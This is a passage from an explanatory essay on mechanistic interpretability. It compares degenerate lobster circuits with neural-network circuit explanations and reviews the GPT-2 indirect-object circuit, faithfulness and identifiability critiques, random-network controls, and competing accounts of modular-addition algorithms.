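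- A shared optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, may favor some workable solutions over others.

Similar training data and similar architecture are closer to similar selection than to inheritance, and they usually occur together. The Pythia models shared both, so we can't tell from the attention heads Trott found there whether data or architecture matters more. To find out, someone would have to change one and keep the other fixed.

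### One rhythm from many circuits

Biologists can also go wrong within a single species by treating one specimen's measurements as typical. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) explored this by modeling a small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve signals to a lobster's stomach. In each cycle, a pacemaker group of neurons fires, then a neuron called LP, then the PY neurons.

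They simplified each group to a single model cell and connected the cells with seven synapses, all of which inhibit the receiving cell. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six, ranging from no connection at all to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

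$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 percent. Prinz and colleagues then kept only the circuits in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, were within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

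These circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength in the range, including zero. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits. It is also weak in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues then picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10 percent on all 15 features, and most synapses within these groups still varied over the whole range.

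Someone who examined just one of these circuits could explain it correctly and still be badly wrong about the rest, because a connection that was essential in one might be missing from another. But some patterns in the relative strengths of connections did carry over, which makes them a better basis for generalizing here than any single value. The pacemaker inhibits each follower through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the successful circuits, the fast synapse tended to be the stronger of the two for LP, and the slow one tended to be strong for PY, so LP recovers sooner and fires first.

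The simulations show that many different circuits *can* produce the rhythm, but they don't prove that lobsters' circuits vary as much. Prinz and colleagues point to experiments in which membrane currents in the same neuron differed severalfold between animals. They also acknowledge that real circuits have to work under various chemical signals, which could rule out many of the simulated circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to examine critically whether real circuits vary so widely. Modelers have nonetheless taken the simulations seriously. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses 100 parameter sets with similar outputs, so that its results don't depend on one arbitrary starting point.

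### Neural networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, using decomposition and localization. Their main example is Olah and colleagues' circuit for detecting curves. It has about 50,000 weights, but its discoverers could describe how it works in a few sentences. One of them built a replacement circuit by setting the weights by hand, and the replacement responded to test images much as the original did.

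Kästner and Crook expect this kind of work to produce generalizable insights, which they consider necessary for safety. They mostly mean insights that help predict what the *same* system will do with new inputs. For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers could explain the error once they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding is useful for understanding CLIP, but it doesn't show whether other image models have such neurons.

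They do offer two reasons to think that insights will transfer between models. Developers increasingly use the same architectures, and Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functional solutions, because harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed. The lobster simulations give this some support, since stricter requirements cut the share of successful circuits from 20 percent to 2.2 percent. But the hundreds of thousands of circuits that remained still differed greatly from one another. The principle may work better for tasks much harder than a three-part rhythm, though how hard a task must be is an empirical question.

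In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza considers whether neural networks are mechanisms at all. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation has to describe physical parts, but a neural network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that explanations of networks can count as mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out the hardware. This stretches the term "sketch", which originally meant a description with gaps that nobody could yet fill, and Levy's complaint about the label applies to it. For most questions about circuits, the hardware makes no difference to the answer, so on Craver and Kaplan's standard the explanation doesn't need to include it.

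Rabiza also claims that mechanistic explanations can identify some rules that hold across models. The evidence is a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, such as one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. Rabiza reports that these features have proved universal across a range of models. But features are only the entities in a mechanism, so even if they are universal, two models could both represent legal language and use that information in quite different ways.

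## The catalogue of neural network circuits and how far its entries can be trusted

Descriptions of neural network circuits are scattered across papers and web articles, with no official catalogue. Researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others. Anyone who wants to generalize from a description first has to know whether it is right about the one network it covers.

### What researchers have collected

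The oldest well-known entries come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues modeled their research program on Theodor Schwann's cell theory, which made three bold claims in 1839. Two are still familiar, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The equivalent claims about networks were that features are the basic units, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

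Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For example, the images they generated to excite these neurons most strongly contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one of the neurons, it stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also found detectors that nobody had thought to look for, such as neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and blur on the other, which probably help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons with several meanings make connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible relationships. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, gathered this work into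 a collection open to additions.

These vision circuits come from old models, and so does the best-known language-model circuit, which researchers found in GPT-2 small in 2022. More recent work studies commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight model. Its neurons have too many unrelated meanings to interpret one by one, so the researchers analyzed a replacement model, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*, in which more interpretable features imitate the MLP layers. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, the researchers trace how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. They take the attention patterns from the original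 model without explaining them, and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model gets wrong.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

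Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes as existence proofs from a biased sample. Failures are hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word before the model started the line that would end with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the features.

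Researchers have put considerable effort into checking and standardizing this kind of work in 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, provides code that reproduces key findings, and notes recent calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. The circuit from GPT-2 shows why such claims are difficult to make.

### The indirect-object circuit

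In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of them, in seven classes, perform most of this task. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first one and record its position. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the *name mover heads* away from John. The name movers therefore attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. Two other classes detect the repetition in another way. Another class makes the right answer less likely,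 perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong, and a class of backup heads normally does something else.

They found these heads by working backward from the output with *path patching*, which replaces a component's output but passes the replacement only to components along a chosen path. Here the replacement was a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Further patching showed what information the heads pass on. Changing the recorded position of the first "John" had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent.

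To measure the circuit's performance, they subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 in the full model. They then replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, and the difference fell by 0.46:

$$\frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 0.87$$

The circuit recovered 87 percent of the behavior, but the MLP layers stayed intact throughout. Without the MLP layers after the first, the model couldn't do the task at all.

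When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. They therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the set that produced the largest gap, they found one for which the two results were 3.09 apart, almost the size of the whole effect. A high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's score, missing it by only 0.1, but did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes.

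The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When both were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. Adding an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary" did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

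### What later checks changed

The figure of 87 percent depends on the test as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when ablating part of a transformer, such as whether to remove a whole head or only one of its connections, and what to put in its place. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in these choices often led to significantly different scores for the same circuit.

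Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set stricter standards:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the original model's performance.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

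Two circuits that researchers had written into networks by hand passed all three tests, so the standards can be met. The indirect-object circuit passed none of them, but Shi and colleagues found that it and the other circuits discovered in trained models were very different from random subnetworks.

Even the size of a circuit depends on how much of the behavior it has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used an automated method to look for indirect-object circuits in a standard model and in one trained adversarially, with inputs designed to cause errors. Both models needed 1,000 connections to recover 85 percent of the behavior. To recover 95 percent, the standard model needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained one only 2,000.

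GPT-2's measured success rate also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues reported that the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 80 percent. The second paper probably uses a stricter measure, since the first counts a success whenever "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if another word scores higher than both.

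The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful for testing automated tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore be reproducing published descriptions from its training data.

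These checks mostly concern which components belong to the circuit and how it scores. They cast less doubt on the roles of the main heads, because Wang and colleagues based those on separate experiments.

### Many explanations of one network

Other circuits could still pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests likewise single out one explanation of one behavior in one network. They picked a network small enough to examine every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

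They first ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, consistently from layer to layer, and found 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit on average. One reason there are so many is that a neuron's output is a number, and someone has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. In another of their XOR networks, the same neuron can be read as "not both inputs are 1" if the boundary is at −0.003 and as "neither input is 1" if it is at 0.321.

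They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. The test for this is the *interchange intervention*. The researcher patches the activations that supposedly hold a variable from a run on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two give the same output:

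$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both scored perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

The problem got worse as the layers widened from two neurons to five. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network larger than these, which tells handwritten zeros from ones.

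These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons run it. Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. In one network, two of the four algorithms that fit are identical except that one inverts the other's labels, with "neither" in place of "or". But other differences are real, and researchers have also proposed rival algorithms for networks that do modular addition.

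### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

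The equivalent in AI is to analyze a network with random weights. According to the paper, several popular methods still return plausible explanations for such a network. These methods include maps of the pixels that supposedly influenced a decision, sparse autoencoders (which search activations for features), circuit discovery and some searches for algorithms.

The paper's experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT did so well that none of the trained layers was statistically distinguishable from them. Random layers scramble the information in the words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn to pick out a word like "terrible". Some results do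 pass this control. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, the last layers of a trained Pythia model clearly beat randomized ones.

The first part of the proposed remedy is to run this comparison routinely. If a researcher analyzes $B$ randomized networks and $m$ of them fit their explanations at least as well as the trained network fits its own, then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

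With 20 randomized networks and no matches, $p$ is 1/21, or just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar. It also argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should report which questions it is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, how uncertain they are, and any alternatives that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. That seems right, since Brachet could hardly have met these requirements when he began staining embryos.

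### How far causal tests narrow the choice

A random control can't be used to choose between two explanations that both fit a trained network. The same paper gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone gives the right output when the other is set to 0. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small, and this criterion also rules out the circuit that contains both.

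An interchange intervention can distinguish these circuits. Suppose that $X$ is 0 and we set $A$ to 1, the value it would have if $X$ were 1. The network now outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, leaving the circuit with both.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have built a general theory, called *causal abstraction*, on such tests. An algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. In the invented circuit for "is" and "are", the variable would be whether the subject is plural, and the corresponding change would be to patch head H. The theory can also accommodate redundancy, since one variable can cover several components. GPT-2's name movers and their backups, for example,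 might together count as a single step that outputs a name.

A realist can answer the worry about identifiability by saying that the network implements a particular algorithm, and that causal abstraction defines what that means. But the realist still needs evidence that picks out the algorithm, and interchange interventions don't always provide it. Both of the XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried had passed this test. They point out that the test applies the theory only in part, because full causal abstraction also has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. The test also becomes too easy if researchers allow a very flexible mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, which can produce a match even though the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

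Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if a network has more than one valid explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to correct GPT-2's errors could use any explanation that shows where to intervene. The choice matters more for generalizing, because two explanations that agree about one network can lead a researcher to expect different things in the next.

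### What an entry needs

For others to build on an entry, it has to specify the model, the behavior and the range of inputs. For the indirect-object circuit, the inputs were sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 behaves differently when both names occur twice. The entry also needs the exact method of intervention and scores for circuits of several sizes, so that readers can tell which results depend on the threshold. It should compare these results with those from randomized networks and from random circuits in the same network. It should also report how many cases the researchers tried, because when a method works in only a quarter of cases, a successful example is little evidence about the rest.

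Most importantly, a catalogue entry should list the alternative explanations that survived the tests, or at least say how thoroughly researchers looked for them. The best starting point for a generalization is what the surviving explanations have in common. For GPT-2 small, this is probably that information about a repeated name steers later heads toward the other name. The exact list of 26 heads is much less certain. The broader claim is a mechanism schema that researchers can look for in other models, though it may not hold there. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads didn't attend to the two names.

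## Modular addition: one task and its competing explanations

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers train small networks to do it on larger clocks, often ones with a prime number of hours. They have explained these networks in more detail than almost any others and revised the explanation several times. The revisions give some idea of which parts of a circuit explanation last.

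### The algorithm step by step

The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and $n-1$, and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. For example, if $n = 59$, $a = 50$ and $b = 20$, the sum is 70 and the answer is 11.

The network learns a vector for each number, and in the best-understood networks these vectors place the numbers around circles. Each circle has a frequency $f$, and each number sits $f/n$ of a turn past the number before it. The coordinates of $a$ on the circle are therefore $\cos(2\pi fa/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi fa/n)$, called Fourier features.

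At frequency 17, the number 50 is at place 24, because $17 \times 50 = 850$, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 59. In the same way, 20 is at place 45. Adding the two rotations gives 69, which is place 10 after subtracting a full turn of 59, and the number at place 10 is 11.

The network then scores every candidate answer $k$ by how close it lies to that place. The score is a cosine, which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others. But the numbers on either side of 11 on this circle, 4 and 18, score 0.994. With only one circle, a small error anywhere in the network could produce the wrong answer. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores:

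$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_f \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{n}\right)$$

The frequencies below are the main ones that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports for one of its networks.

| Candidate $k$ | $f=17$ | $f=3$ | $f=44$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 4 and 18 | 0.994 | −0.618 | 0.185 | 0.56 |
| 31 and 50 | 0.080 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 1.94 |

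Numbers that are neighbors on one circle are usually far apart on another, which rules out 4 and 18. The strongest remaining alternatives are 31 and 50, which score well below the correct answer.

### Clock and Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out this algorithm from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they had trained on 30 percent of all pairs for $n = 113$. It used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They argued that the attention and MLP layers add the angles by means of two standard identities, one of which is

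$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi f}{n}$$

A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss by 70 percent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a pattern at a single frequency.

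The identity requires the network to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. To see what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with $n = 59$. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed at the same value for every token, so its attention layer could only add the vectors for $a$ and $b$. Both networks learned the task. Zhong and colleagues called the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and concluded that the fixed-attention network used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

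The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This requires something like an absolute value, which neurons can easily compute, and no multiplication. The score for each frequency becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{n}\right)$$

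The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the center, so its slice is hard to identify. In the worked example this happens at frequency 3, where 50 and 20 are at places 32 and 1 and the factor is 0.08. The factor is 0.44 at frequency 17 and 0.39 at frequency 44, which is enough for 11 to come out ahead, 0.91 to 0.70.

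Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the scores respond to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The Pizza treats the two inputs alike. The fixed-attention network scored 99 percent and the ordinary-attention network 33 percent. *Distance irrelevance* is high when the correct answer's score doesn't depend on the gap between $a$ and $b$. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary-attention network 0.85. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75 percent.

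They also trained networks with attention of intermediate strength. The stronger the attention, the more likely a network was to learn the Clock, though wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had clean circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

If such a small change in design led to a different algorithm for the same simple task, there seemed little hope of generalizing about larger networks.

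### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

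Since 59 is prime, it has no factors that give such remainders. But a neuron at frequency 17 can respond to a group of sums that are close together on that frequency's circle, such as 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25, which are spaced 7 apart modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues call this an *approximate coset*. At frequency 3, the corresponding group around 11 is 30, 50, 11, 31 and 51, so the two groups share only 11.

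How many frequencies does a network need? Suppose that it has $m$ of them, chosen at random, so that the correct answer scores $m$. We want it to beat every rival by more than $\delta m$, with a probability of at least $\rho$. McCracken and colleagues give this as a sufficient condition:

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$ and $\rho = \delta = 1/2$, the right-hand side is $8.155/0.838 \approx 9.7$, so 10 frequencies should be enough. Networks of this kind usually learn between three and seven, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A lead of half the maximum score is also more than a network needs. The three frequencies in the worked example give a lead of 1.06 out of 3, or about a third. With $\delta \approx 0.156$ and $\rho = 1/2$, the condition reduces to $m > \ln n$, and five frequencies are enough.

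The formula therefore can't predict how many frequencies a given network will learn until someone chooses $\delta$ and $\rho$, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which values are realistic. The proof is also heuristic, because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates how far wrong answers score below the correct one.

The more useful prediction is that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs with $n$ from 3 to 4,999 and on both kinds of transformer with $n$ from 7 to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the results very well.

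They found one clear exception, an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency (about $n/2$). Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they don't know why.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined a network of the exceptional kind, with 512 neurons and $n = 23$, and found all 11 frequencies. In their explanation, each neuron contributes a cosine that peaks at the right answer, plus unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase (how far its wave is shifted). When the phases of the neurons at one frequency are evenly spread, the unwanted waves cancel out and the useful ones add up, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. In their idealized version of the network, two false peaks remain, at $2a$ and $2b$, because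 each neuron's contribution still depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. They are about half as high as the correct peak. For 50 + 20 on a clock with 59 hours, the false peaks would be at 41 and 40.

### One geometry for both networks

McCracken's template leaves room for Clock and Pizza to be distinct versions of it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the networks behind the two names compute in the same way. They took all the first-layer neurons at one frequency and plotted each pair $(a,b)$ as a point, using the neurons' inputs as its coordinates. For $n = 59$ there are 3,481 pairs, and the shape they form depends on what the network has computed by then:

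- If it has already added the angles, as in the Clock, pairs with the same sum coincide and the points form a circle.
- If it has added the two vectors, as in the Pizza, they fill a disc.
- If it has kept $a$ and $b$ apart, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each pair has one position on each of two circles.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that only the disc and the torus are possible if every neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ and the phases meet some further assumptions. The disc appears when each neuron's two waves have the same phase. But a sum of two separate waves contains no product of $a$ and $b$, so assuming this form already rules out the Clock. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether trained networks have this form.

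They first examined the example Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation at the plotted frequency, and the points formed a disc. They then trained four types of network, with 703 of each according to the appendix: the two transformers, an MLP that adds the two input vectors, and an MLP that receives them side by side. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair $(a, b)$ that activated it most. In the transformers and the adding MLP, $a$ and $b$ were usually equal or nearly equal, as a disc requires. This was not the case in the side-by-side MLP, where the points formed a torus.

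Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the types using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two transformers was about 0.02 to 0.03, while the side-by-side MLP was between 0.17 and 0.29 from the other three types. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

That conclusion is too strong unless it is limited to the first layer. In networks with two or three layers, the later layers do form circles, and the output has to be close to a circle because the correct answer depends only on $a+b$. Even in the first layer, a few neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention contain the product term that the Clock requires. The two transformers also remain far apart on gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.775. Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference, but it now looks like a difference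 of degree between similar networks, with ordinary attention moving a network part of the way from the pure Pizza to the pure Clock.

All these revisions kept the circles, the small set of frequencies in networks with trainable embeddings, and the final sum of cosines. The disagreements were about the middle step, where the network combines $a$ with $b$.

### The same dispute over permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another gives a third, so a network can learn to combine permutations much as it learns to add. Mathematicians call both systems groups. The main difference is that order matters when combining permutations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which researchers train a network on a random 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs of permutations and test it on the other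 8,640.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. In this algorithm, the network uses a representation $\rho$, which maps each element to a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The score for candidate $k$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(k)^{-1}$, which is highest when $k$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine in the Clock's score.

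Chughtai and colleagues' main network, trained to combine permutations of five objects, used two representations. One assigns each permutation +1 if it is even or −1 if it is odd. The other, the "standard" representation, assigns each permutation a 4-by-4 matrix. Together they accounted for nearly all the variance in the network's embeddings. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for the combined permutation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. They found the same algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups.

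In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks rely on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and on their cosets. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that move object 1 to position 4 form a coset. If the first permutation moves object 1 to position 3 and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, the combined permutation must be one of those 24. A few facts of this kind are enough to identify the combined permutation.

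The two accounts are hard to separate because the mathematics overlaps. A simple linear formula applied to a permutation's standard matrix shows where each object goes. Similarly, the +1 or −1 shows which of two cosets, the even or the odd permutations, the permutation belongs to. A network that tracked cosets would therefore also have embeddings that match these representations, and it would also fail when researchers removed the matching activity. Chughtai's results were good evidence about what information the network uses, but weaker evidence that it multiplies matrices.

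Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They used their explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. This is a stricter check than ablation because any gap in the explanation weakens the bound.

McCracken and colleagues side with Stander. Since their approximate cosets include ordinary ones, they regard modular addition and permutations as two cases of the same pattern. They conjecture that networks will learn approximate cosets for every group, but they haven't tested this on the many groups in between.

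### Discovery or loose description

Part of the unification by McCracken et al. is true by definition. They prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they count any run of neighboring numbers on a neuron's circle as an approximate coset, however long the run is. They acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem, because every wave is positive on such a run.

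The idea's history also gives some reason to doubt it. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever $n$ has factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that didn't, so the researchers widened the definition to include both kinds. That may have been right, since the two kinds behaved alike, but because they widened the definition to fit these results, the fit isn't evidence for it.

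The unification still makes claims that could have been false. The definition doesn't imply that neurons follow waves or that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues tested the first claim by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks they had trained with many combinations of settings, and in most cases accuracy didn't fall.

A related case also suggests that a network can look more unusual than it is. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly every frequency, which looked messier than the algorithm for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent messiness to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if we write each number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product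 is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that a transformer trained to multiply with $n = 113$ used only a few frequencies, much like the networks that add.

Several observations would count against the unified account of modular addition:

- *Too many frequencies.* In a network with a trainable embedding, the number of frequencies might turn out to grow in proportion to $n$. The difference would be easy to see at $n = 4{,}999$, where $\ln n$ is 8.5 and half of $n$ is about 2,500.
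- *Neurons that aren't waves.* An accurate network might fail when researchers replace its first-layer neurons with the best-fitting waves. The networks without clean circles that Zhong and colleagues found are the obvious place to look. McCracken and colleagues explain some of the odd shapes as plots that combine two frequencies, but Zhong's test scored each dimension separately, so a network with one clean wave per dimension would have passed it.
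- *A circle in the first layer.* This would refute the claim that the Clock doesn't arise in practice, but not the broader template, which allows for it.

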